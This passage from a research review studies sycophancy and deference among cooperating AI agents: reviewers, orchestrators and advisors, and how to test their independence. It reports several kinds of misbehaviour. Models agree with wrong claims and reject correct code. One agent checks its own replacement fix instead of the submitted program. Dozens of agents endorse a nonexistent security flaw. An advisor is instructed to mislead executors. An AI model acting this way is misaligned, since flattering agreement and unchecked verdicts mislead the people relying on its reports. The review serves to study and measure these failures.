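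The reviewers in these studies had no relationship with whoever wrote the note, so the results resemble Hu and Qu's speaker-free floor more than deference to a superior. Some movement toward the previous scores may be reasonable, since the judges didn't know those scores were random. But a pipeline that requires two passing reviews and shows the first to the second reviewer counts part of the first review twice.

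### Reviewers that find faults in correct code

Asking for faults can suggest a verdict, even if the request doesn't give anyone's opinion. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met a written requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, and another also told the model to explain and fix any fault it found. GPT-4o rejected 26% of one set of correct programs with the short prompt and 73% with the longer one. In almost half of the study's explanations for false rejections, the models alleged a logic error, and in another 14% they cited a requirement that nobody had stated.

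The effect is much smaller in current models. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six models in November 2026, after removing programs that failed stronger tests. The longer prompt raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. Many of the rejected programs turned out to be faulty, and with corrected labels the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search for hidden faults concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. The increase was also smaller in stronger models. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 1.9 points in Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 in Claude Haiku 5.5.

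So some of the apparent overcriticism was good reviewing, and the longer prompt also had benefits. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time, so a developer might well accept a few more false alarms.

A reviewer that can run code may still fail to check its own complaint. Farrag also tested OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A working fix doesn't show that the original was broken. The agent rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct, though it accepted no faulty ones.

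Instructing reviewers to be critical does not ensure their independence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including reviewers assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a reported security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. One practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Because the claim under review alleged a flaw in the library, finding fault with the library meant agreeing with the previous agent.

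### What senior agents do with the reports

After receiving subagents' reports, the orchestrator has to decide how much weight to give them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* by putting eight models in charge of simulated institutions. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance and changed one part of it at a time, so the experiments measure how the senior agent responds to reports, not how subagents respond to the senior agent.

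In the first simulation, a judge ruled on a real US Supreme Court case after reading lawyers' arguments that misstated one procedural fact. The case record contained the correct fact. The lawyers' false version appeared in only 2.9% of rulings, though some models may have remembered the case instead of checking the record.

In the second, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry summarised evidence from witnesses who had attached two limitations to each main claim, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, the chair omitted both limitations from 20 to 65% of the claims it cited. Losing limitations between agents in this way could make a tentative report look like firm agreement. The exact rates are uncertain, because three human annotators' estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85% for the same sample.

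In the third simulation, which is the most relevant to accommodation, a model read a scientific paper and four reviews, then decided whether to accept the paper. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one specific review argued for it. The models followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. But models that read the paper without reviews disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The reviews had no measurable effect on Opus 5 but raised GLM-5.3's rate of disagreement by 47 points. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made little difference.

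The models did respond to review quality. When two vague reviews opposed two specific ones, the models sided with the specific reviews more often than their reading of the paper alone would predict. In a smaller test, however, support for the vague side rose as its majority grew: 28% at two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

A prompt that told the senior agents to decide independently reduced their rate of following from 48% to 28%. It also reduced how often they followed a majority that gave specific reasons and agreed with the conference's decision, from 99% to 91%. Since the conference's decisions may have been wrong for some papers, neither result directly measures a change in accuracy.

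The senior agent is the one asking for advice, so these results show an asker giving way to its advisors. In a live pipeline, the majority might only be repeating a suspicion that came from the senior agent's request, which Xie and colleagues didn't test. They also had no comparison without a hierarchy, so the results don't show whether a senior role makes a model more or less likely to follow the majority.

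### How much of the loss is accommodation

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of the loss in delegation comes from accommodation, because none of these studies reran a subagent on the same task without the orchestrator's belief in the request. Accommodation probably accounts for the smaller part. Even a completely independent subagent would answer the wrong question if that was the only one it received, and its findings would be lost if it left them out of its report.

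Accommodation could explain more of the loss in review, where a wrong label or a vague majority did change verdicts, but the models may instead have given too much weight to whatever they read. The distinction matters for developers because, if subagents mainly answer altered questions, sending them the user's original wording alongside the orchestrator's request should help more than telling them to be independent.

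## Advisor tools in use and advisors trained for the job

Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, forwards the executor's whole transcript to the advisor. The advisor therefore sees the user's original wording and is less likely to answer an altered question than the subagents in Stojanovska and colleagues' study. Several research groups have also trained small models specifically to advise other agents. Their results show that advice can greatly improve an executor's performance, but show much less about how far the advice depends on what the executor already thinks.

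### What the advisor reads and what the executor may ignore

When the executor calls for advice, Anthropic's server runs the advisor under a system prompt that Anthropic supplies. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens.

The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file that the executor skipped. In the cache example, an executor that suspects the cache will mostly read cache code. Even an advisor that ignored the executor's theory would have little evidence about the import script, and could at best suggest opening it.

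Anthropic's suggested prompt for coding tasks tells the executor to "give the advice serious weight". The executor may depart from the advice if a recommended step fails when tried, or if a file or other primary source contradicts a specific claim. A pass on the executor's own test isn't reason enough, because the test may not check for the problem the advice addresses. If the advice conflicts with the executor's earlier findings, the executor should call the advisor again and describe the conflict.

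That second call brings the disagreement into the open, which is better than silently dropping either view. But the advisor already saw the executor's evidence in the first call. Unless the executor has found something new, the second call only adds emphasis and shows that the executor is unconvinced, which is accommodation pressure in the sense used here. An advisor that then reverses itself may have noticed evidence it had underweighted, or it may just be yielding to the pressure.

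The advisor also responds to text addressed to it inside the transcript. Anthropic found that the most effective way to get shorter advice was to include a line in the user's message asking the advisor to stay under 80 words. A line from the executor asking for confirmation might also influence the advice. Developers who want to check for this can read the advice from the older Opus 4.8, which returns plain text, but not from Opus 5.5, which encrypts its advice so that only the executor can read it.

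### Gains, costs and timing

At the launch, Anthropic reported results for Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, the pair scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The comparison doesn't isolate the advisor's effect, because Sonnet alone ran with step-by-step thinking on, while the pair ran with it off and with a special coding prompt. Turning off thinking may explain some of the saving and may also have lowered the pair's score.

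The gain was larger for a weaker executor. On BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Haiku with the advisor scored 29% below Sonnet alone but cost 85% less.

Anthropic's documentation notes that the benefit of an advisor shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Its tests of a short reminder to consult the advisor fit this pattern. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's.

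A model's performance can rise or fall when a copy of itself advises it. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 54.9% of a set of tool-use tasks alone and 60.4% with a second Sonnet 4.6 advising it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 1.4 points from the same arrangement. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3's success rate on questions that required combining several passages fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when another Kimi K3 advised it.

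Executors are not very good at knowing when to ask for advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 software problems and compared ways of deciding when to consult, with at most four consultations per task.

| Who decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no advisor) | 0 | 18.0% |
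| The orchestrating model | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| A rule: start, end and when stuck | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| A small trained controller | 2.78 | 48.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.0% when it did the work itself, at about twice the cost of the trained controller. Consulting at every opportunity solved only 34.0% with a limit of four calls but 54.7% with a limit of ten, so the lower score was partly due to early calls using up the allowance. On a set of command-line tasks, the controller did no better than the simple rule.

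The controller made more than half of its calls on the software problems just before the executor submitted its work. These late checks are evidently useful, but by then the transcript contains nearly everything the executor believes. Anthropic recommends both a late call and an early one, made after the executor has looked around but before it commits to an approach. The early call exposes the advisor to less of the executor's theory. Calling too early can hurt performance, though. On tasks where executors normally waited until at least their seventh turn, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

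### Why a higher score doesn't show independence

An advisor that has read the transcript cannot give a blind answer. Anthropic's guide for its coding software nevertheless recommends pairing Opus with a second Opus when "an independent check matters more than cost". The second Opus runs separately and may well catch slips, but it starts from the first one's account of the problem and probably overlooks many of the same things.

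The published gains don't show how independent the advice is. Suppose an executor solves 60 of 100 tasks. It misdiagnoses the problem in 20 of its failures, and in the other 20 it diagnoses the problem correctly but botches the repair. An advisor that accepts every diagnosis and only improves the repairs could raise the score to 80 without correcting a single wrong diagnosis.

### Training an advisor on results

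Developers can also train the advisor. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model to advise a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The small model writes several pieces of advice for a task, and the larger model answers with each. Training then makes the small model more likely to give the kind of advice that led to better answers, without anyone rating the advice itself.

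Polezhaev and colleagues apply this to agents in the middle of a task. They pick a random point in the agent's run, have the advisor write 16 pieces of advice for that point, and let the agent continue from there with each one. In the simplest case, the i-th piece earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 if the agent finally succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its weight in training is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

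In a version of the cache example with only four pieces of advice, the advisor names the import script in one, and the agent succeeds. In the other three, the advisor accepts the cache theory, and the agent fails. The objection to the cache theory gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so the advisor becomes more likely to object in similar situations. Under approval training, raters who shared the agent's suspicion might have preferred the other three.

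This is a good reason to expect harmful agreement to be less common, but it depends on several conditions. The advisor must object at least occasionally. If all four pieces of advice accept the cache theory, they all get zero reward, and the method discards the group because the rewards are identical. The agent also has to act on objections. If it follows a correct objection with probability u, the average reward is u for objecting and zero for agreeing, so an agent that never follows objections gives its advisor no incentive to object.

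Rewarding results can even favour deference when the agent is right more often than its advisor, as in one version of the earlier worked example. This could easily happen with the trained advisors in these studies, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters and often advised much larger models.

The "result" may also be somebody's approval. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to help write reviews for named people and rewarded it for matching the length each person secretly preferred. It learned these preferences, scoring 0.94 out of 1. Matching a preferred length is harmless, but a reward for matching the reader's opinion would presumably teach agreement just as well.

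The table compares executors working alone, with an untrained small advisor, and with the same advisor after training.

| Study | Task and executor | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Tax returns, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | Multi-passage questions, Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | Simulated household tasks, Qwen3-4B | 23.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% |
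| Agrawal and colleagues | Tool use, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8% | 56.1% | 67.8% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9% | 54.2% | 63.1% |

Training makes small advisors more useful, and the benefit often carries over to executors they weren't trained with. The advisor trained with Qwen3-4B raised Kimi K3's score on the multi-passage questions from 38.6% to 51.0%, although using a second Kimi K3 as the advisor had lowered it. However, Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain on a set of mathematics problems where the executor already did well.

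These experiments measured whether the executor succeeded. They didn't compare the advice with a blind answer, so they don't show whether training on results made the advisors less inclined to agree.

Some of the benefit came from agreeing with the agent. In Polezhaev and colleagues' web-research tasks, the larger of two agents gained most from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. In one example, the agent had found the right title of a scientific paper. An untrained advisor told it to investigate a supposed mismatch, and the agent ran out of budget. In a matching run, the trained advisor told the agent to submit the title. Anyone who measured independence by counting disagreements would have rated the untrained advisor higher.

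Training on results can also teach an advisor to solve the problem itself instead of giving advice. On self-contained mathematics problems, Polezhaev and colleagues' advisor began, after a few hundred training steps, to supply complete solutions that the agent could follow. This strategy maximizes the reward if the solutions are correct and the agent always copies them. The advisor may then be free of the agent's influence, but the agent no longer contributes a second opinion.

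### Showing the advisor a first attempt

Hiding the asking agent's view from the advisor protects the advisor's independence, but it also hides the work the advisor is supposed to improve. In Asawa and colleagues' basic setup, the advisor sees only the task. In their other setup, the larger model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the larger model revises. On the tax problems, the advisor learned more effectively when it saw an attempt, but this doubled the number of calls to the larger model.

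Their explanation is that seeing the attempt lets the advisor check work instead of generating guidance. This is plausible, because an advisor that sees a finished tax calculation can look for actual errors, without having to guess in advance where the other model will go wrong. Commenting on a specific attempt should also leave less room for harmful advice.

Seeing the attempt was not enough by itself, because the untrained advisor also saw one and the larger model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test set had only 25 problems, but the result shows that a poor checker can lead a model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

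A first attempt also contains assumptions that the advisor may accept without question. If it treats some income as exempt when it isn't, the advisor may check only the arithmetic. Outcome training should discourage this, because a return with the wrong exemption gets no reward even if its arithmetic is correct. The better learning on the tax task therefore supports showing attempts to an advisor trained this way much more strongly than it supports showing them to an ordinary model.

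### How executors use advice

Good advice helps only if the executor can tell it from bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, could do so. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer in an online marketplace that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. A separate advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

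Without advice, the models' success rates averaged between 67% and 74%. Helpful advice raised success by an average of 19.9 points, to about 91%, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6 points. Doing well unaided didn't reliably protect a model from misleading advice. Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites but only 10 on the code.

The models could still recognise the difference when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the misleading advisor's recommended actions −0.47 on average and the helpful advisor's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models failed because they misplaced their trust, not because they were unable to judge the advice. There were only 4 to 10 tasks of each kind, so the individual figures are rough.

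Two remedies helped, at a price. Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points under misleading advice but cost 15.6 under helpful advice. The other remedy asks the model, in separate contexts, what it would do without advice and how good the advised action looks. It then picks the action with the highest score:

τ × (1 if it is the model's own choice) + λ × (1 if it is the advised choice)

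Here τ is the model's estimated success rate without advice, and λ is an estimate of how helpful the advisor is. This recovered 36.4 points when the advice was misleading but lost 17.2 points when it was helpful.

The formula explains why the second remedy discards so much good advice. With Robinson and colleagues' settings, a λ that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.25·v·|v| after the first rating v. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the advice then overrides the model's own choice only if v is above 0.89, far higher than the average rating for helpful advice. In tasks with a single decision, using the remedy is therefore close to ignoring the advisor.

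Sowietzki and colleagues found almost the opposite problem, in which executors ignored relevant advice. With their trained controller choosing when to consult, this was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures on software problems. A language model labelled the causes, and people checked a sample of its labels. The executors ignored advice most often just before submitting.

The two results may be compatible, because the advice came at different stages. Robinson and colleagues' models received it before each choice, when they had little or no work to defend, while many of Sowietzki and colleagues' executors had already finished a repair. Perhaps executors trust advice too readily before they commit and too little afterwards, though nobody has compared the two stages directly. Neither experiment covers sycophantic advice, which matters most for accommodation. Such advice confirms what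 the executor already thinks, so the executor has even less reason to question it than advice meant to pull it away from the right answer.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents on how their models should behave, and both companies call for honest disagreement. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should tell people things they may not want to hear and disagree with experts when it has good reason. It says Claude should treat other AI agents, including copies of itself, much as it would treat colleagues. Claude should extend reasonable good faith but also raise disagreements and stay suitably guarded. The constitution also says Claude should not go along with a group of agents that is drifting toward something harmful or deceptive.

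OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, tells models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user. It also says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it, which is close to the definition of independence used here. The rule is about users, but an agent asking for advice often takes the user's place in the conversation. The Model Spec also gives instructions in tool outputs no authority by default, so an executor should weigh advice it receives as tool output, much as Anthropic's suggested prompt recommends.

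These documents state aims, and the behaviour that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured in recent models from both companies falls short of them.

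## How to test independence without penalising helpful adaptation

Whether an advisor meets these aims is testable. The hard part is deciding which changes in its advice to count against it.

### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

An advisor can agree with the asking agent for at least five reasons. Both may know the answer. The advisor may have reached the agent's answer by chance, since models often answer differently when asked twice. The agent may have supplied good evidence. The advisor may be repeating an unsupported assertion it read, whoever wrote it, or accepting it because this particular agent made it. An agreement rate counts all five, although only the last two show a lack of independence.

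*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only *inappropriate agreement*, which means validating a claim that calls for correction, and treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error. The distinction affects how to interpret the data behind approval training. In three collections of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But the margin was often largest where the user was right, and someone counting all agreement together would have attributed that to a taste for flattery. Flattery may still explain some of the preference, because in one collection people favoured agreeable replies to invalid moral claims by 23 points.

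### Seven versions of each question

A fuller test puts every question to the advisor in seven versions, or arms.

| Arm | What the advisor reads | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The question, the log and the script | The advisor's own answer |
| Neutral re-ask | The same, plus filler text that asserts nothing | Random change |
| Unattributed wrong answer | "The cache is causing the crash," with no source | Response to text |
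| Agent's wrong answer | The same claim as the asking agent's view | Response to the asker |
| Agent's right answer | "The import script is causing the crash," as the agent's view | Response to an unsupported correction |
| Agent's right answer with evidence | The same view, plus a test result that the advisor hadn't seen | Response to evidence |
| Changed asker | The blind question with a different description of the agent's expertise or constraints | Helpful adaptation |

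The wrong answer should be plausible. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad had a separate model score the options for each question and used the highest-scoring wrong one. The request should also state that the asking agent has seen the same files as the advisor.

The evidence should come from the same source as the bare assertion, because a test that changes the source and the evidence together can't separate their effects. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models notes that supported the right answers to questions they had got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its mistakes on average when the notes were presented as reference notes, but 53.9% when the same notes were presented as the user's own claims. The other three models showed similar or larger drops.

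The advisor also needs enough tokens to finish its reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to respond, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A tight limit can also hide harm. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to respond immediately, but it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers when it could write a full reply.

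*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoPE-Bench, the closest published test. It asks each question in six forms. One is neutral, two add a user's right or wrong opinion, and two add a passage that supports the model's answer or a different one. The sixth combines a user's wrong opinion with a passage that supports a third answer. In that form, one model followed the passage 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5%. This combination would be a good addition to the seven arms, because real requests often contain both a mistaken theory and the evidence against it. However, CoPE-Bench has no unattributed assertion, so it can't separate the effect of the asker from the effect of the text. It also scores only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the model corrects its mistakes.

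### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An advisor answers 400 questions blind and gets 300 right. The experimenter then counts how many of those 300 answers become wrong in three other arms.

| Arm | Right answers that became wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral re-ask | 15 | 5% |
| Unattributed wrong answer | 66 | 22% |
| Agent's wrong answer | 90 | 30% |

Random change accounts for 5 points. The unattributed assertion adds 17, and attributing it to the asking agent adds 8 more. A tester who ran only the blind arm and the arm with the agent's wrong answer would have reported a harmful revision rate of 30% and probably called it sycophancy. Hiding who made the claim would remove at most 8 of those points, and the 17 from the assertion itself would remain as long as the claim stayed in the request. In Hu and Qu's experiments on small models, the assertion itself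 accounted for an even larger part.

The 8 points are a net figure, since attributing the wrong answer to the agent may make the advisor more likely to give it on some questions and less likely on others. They also combine the effect of naming any speaker with the effect of naming the agent the advisor is answering. An extra arm that attributes the wrong answer to a third party would separate the two effects.

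Suppose that, of the 100 answers that were wrong when blind, 45 become right when the agent merely asserts the right answer and 70 when it also gives evidence. The evidence therefore adds 25 points. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on the outcome. By that standard, the 25-point gain is a better sign of good judgement than the 45 corrections, because the advisor had no way of knowing that the bare assertions were right. Some of the 45 may also be random change, which the re-ask arm would show.

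### How many questions the test needs

The 8-point gap is easy to miss. If a different set of questions goes into each arm, the number needed per arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% power. With p₁ = 0.22 and p₂ = 0.30, n is about 470. These must be questions that the advisor gets right when blind, so with an accuracy of 75% the experimenter would have to start with about 630 per arm. With only 300 usable questions, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 61%.

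Using the same questions in every arm helps because some answers are easy to flip whoever makes the claim. Suppose 60 of the 66 answers overturned by the unattributed claim were also overturned by the agent's claim, which overturned 90 in all. Then 30 answers flipped only with the agent's name and 6 only without it. A paired test uses only those 36 questions, and with this pattern about 145 usable questions would give the same 80% power. If flips in one arm did not help predict flips in the other, pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

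### Testing adaptation

The arm with the changed asker needs its own scoring, because part of the reply ought to change.

| What changes in the request | Diagnosis | Recommendation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's expertise | Same | Same | Should change |
| A real constraint | Same | Should change | May change |
| The agent's unsupported opinion | Same | Same | May change, to address the opinion |

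An agent that has never opened the import script needs more explanation than the one that wrote it, but the advisor should tell both that the same line needs repair. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) similarly instructs a model to give human novices step-by-step directions with little jargon, and human experts short, technical replies. *ExPerT* (2026) also reorders explanations so that novices can follow them without prior knowledge.

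Medical researchers use the same logic to find changes that shouldn't matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) swapped or removed gender markers in patients' cases, or made the patient sound less certain, and compared the treatment decisions of models and people. It left out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where gender is relevant. A test of advisors needs similar screening, because the recommendation should differ if an expert could safely carry out a repair but a novice couldn't. Some inconsistency is also normal, which is why *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) measures models' sensitivity to such changes against physicians'. If an advisor's recommendation differs on 6% of questions when it receives an identical request twice, a 7% difference between novice and expert is very little evidence that expertise affected the recommendation.

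The experimenter could add the constraint that nobody may edit the import script until the next release. A good advisor would still identify the script as the cause but would now suggest restoring the missing prices after each import. An advisor that kept recommending a fix to the script would be independent but would not help the agent.

In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The arm that includes the agent's wrong answer is therefore worth repeating under each description of the asker. An advisor might treat novices and experts alike until the expert states a mistaken theory.

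### The Bayesian measure

An advisor can also lose confidence in a right answer without changing it, which a count of flipped answers wouldn't show. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures changes in the probabilities a model states, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

They ask the model for the probability of an outcome X, and for the probability of some evidence E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X that would be consistent with those answers once E is known:

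P*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

The model also states the probability of X given E directly, in three conditions: when the prompt mentions no opinion, when a named third party believes X, and when the user believes X. Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy as the change in log odds from the third-party condition to the user condition:

ln[p_user / (1 − p_user)] − ln[p_third / (1 − p_third)]

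The third party is the baseline because anyone's belief carries some information. A separate measure is the change in *Bayesian error*, the typical distance between the stated probability and P*.

In an invented example, X is the claim that the cache is at fault. An advisor gives X a prior probability of 0.30, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.80 if X is true and 0.20 if it is false, so by Bayes' rule P* is 0.63. The advisor states 0.55 when it sees no opinion, 0.60 when a third party blames the cache and 0.75 when the asking agent does. The stated odds are 1.5 when the belief is a third party's and 3 when it is the asking agent's, so the sycophancy score is the natural log of 2, or 0.69. The advisor's error relative to P* grows from 0.08 when it sees no opinion to 0.12 when the asking agent blames the cache.

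Atwell and colleagues applied this to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of morality and cultural acceptability. The table gives the average changes in log odds.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's opinion to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
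| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All the user effects were statistically significant, but the odds ratios ranged from about 3.2 in the smallest model to about 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini responded mainly to whether anyone held the belief.

The effect on Bayesian error depended on how far the model had already moved on the evidence. When it had moved too far, error rose, since any further push in that direction must increase it. When it had moved too little, agreeing with the user usually brought it nearer to P*. An advisor that underrates evidence can therefore look more rational when it flatters an agent that happens to be right.

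A model can be consistent by this measure and still be wrong, because P* comes from its own estimates. The error also depends on how the models are asked. With no opinion present, their average error was 0.43 when they had to say how many times out of ten they would give an answer, and 0.31 when they stated a probability directly.

The user effect can also be misleading on its own. When Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model had mostly stopped favouring the user and had started giving way to opinions regardless of who held them.

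### Questions without a known answer

Whether to rewrite the import script now or after the next release is partly a matter of judgement, so the experimenter has no correct answer to compare the advice against. One solution is to present opposing views in separate requests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics of this kind, the model agreed with whatever the user said 93% of the time on average. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it rejected the opposite claim about as often. Testing only the first claim would have misclassified this stable preference as sycophancy.

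A model can't answer fully blind when the question is about the asker's own opinion or conduct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) instead has the model judge an opinion attributed to someone else, then checks whether its stance changes when the same opinion is attributed to the user. This isolates the effect of whose opinion it is, but not the effect of the text itself, which the model reads both times.

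Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, use a graded measure. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to credulous, and had judge models estimate the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed. For each claim they then fitted

ln[c / (1 − c)] = α + β · ln[v / (1 − v)]

where v is the probability expressed in the prompt and c the probability expressed in the reply. The Pander Score is 100 times the average β. Zero means that the reply doesn't track the user's belief at all.

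In conversation, scores for leading models in August 2026 ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which was not distinguishable from zero, to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the prompt assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 rose to 19. If a model with no leaning of its own scored 28, its reply would move from 35% to 65% as the user's belief went from 10% to 90%. With a score of 70, it would move from 18% to 82%.

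Some deference to instructions is appropriate, but Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered. Agents mostly send each other instructions, so a test with only conversational questions could make an advisor look much more independent than it would be in use.

### The limits of model judges

Most of these measures require judging thousands of replies, and researchers usually use a language model as the judge. Its agreement with humans varies with the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge matched human verdicts on about 92% of 299 replies. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026) gave the same score as a human on 27 of 50 replies and agreed on pass or fail for 39.

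Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *FIGS* (2026), two judge models agreed with the final human labels for sycophancy more closely than the human raters agreed with one another.

Some judge models are too lenient. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), human reviewers checked 530 tutoring replies on which two judge models had disagreed, and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. In a sample of 100 replies on which the models had agreed, the reviewers overturned 10 passing verdicts. The borderline replies tended to mix reassurance, hedging and correction, as a tactful advisor's would.

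Even random mistakes by a judge make a small effect harder to find. If a judge misreads 8% of the replies in each arm of the invented example, the 8-point gap shrinks to 6.7 and the unpaired test needs about 725 usable questions per arm instead of 470. Mistakes that differ between arms are worse, because they can create a gap or hide one. Where a question has a known answer, the judge should therefore only identify the cause given in the reply, without seeing the request. Tone is a poor guide to whether a model has abandoned its answer. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "I apologize" but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers.

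### Stubborn and contrarian advisors

An advisor can resist wrong suggestions without having good judgement. The table shows how four extreme types of advisor would perform if their answers never varied at random.

| Advisor | Right answers lost when the agent is wrong | Right answers lost when the agent is right | Mistakes corrected by assertion | Mistakes corrected by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
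| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows only evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A test that used only wrong answers from the agent would give the last three types the same perfect score. The arm in which the agent gives the right answer identifies the contrarian, provided it includes questions the advisor had already answered correctly. Code reviewers that reject sound programs when told to look for faults make a milder form of the contrarian's error. To tell the stubborn advisor from the good one, the test must also present evidence.

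Stubbornness is a practical problem in current models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggested answers to models that always differed from the model's first answer, and half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would have adopted 50%, so Opus 5, which looks far more independent, must have rejected many right suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted many wrong ones.

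Training against sycophancy can produce the same stubbornness. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep their right answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B then gave way 32.9 points less often. Evidence also corrected its mistakes less often, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when it came as the user's claim. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same training reduced giving way by 41.9 points and increased correction by about 10 points.

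Training on both skills together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 model-dataset combinations. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training, did worst.

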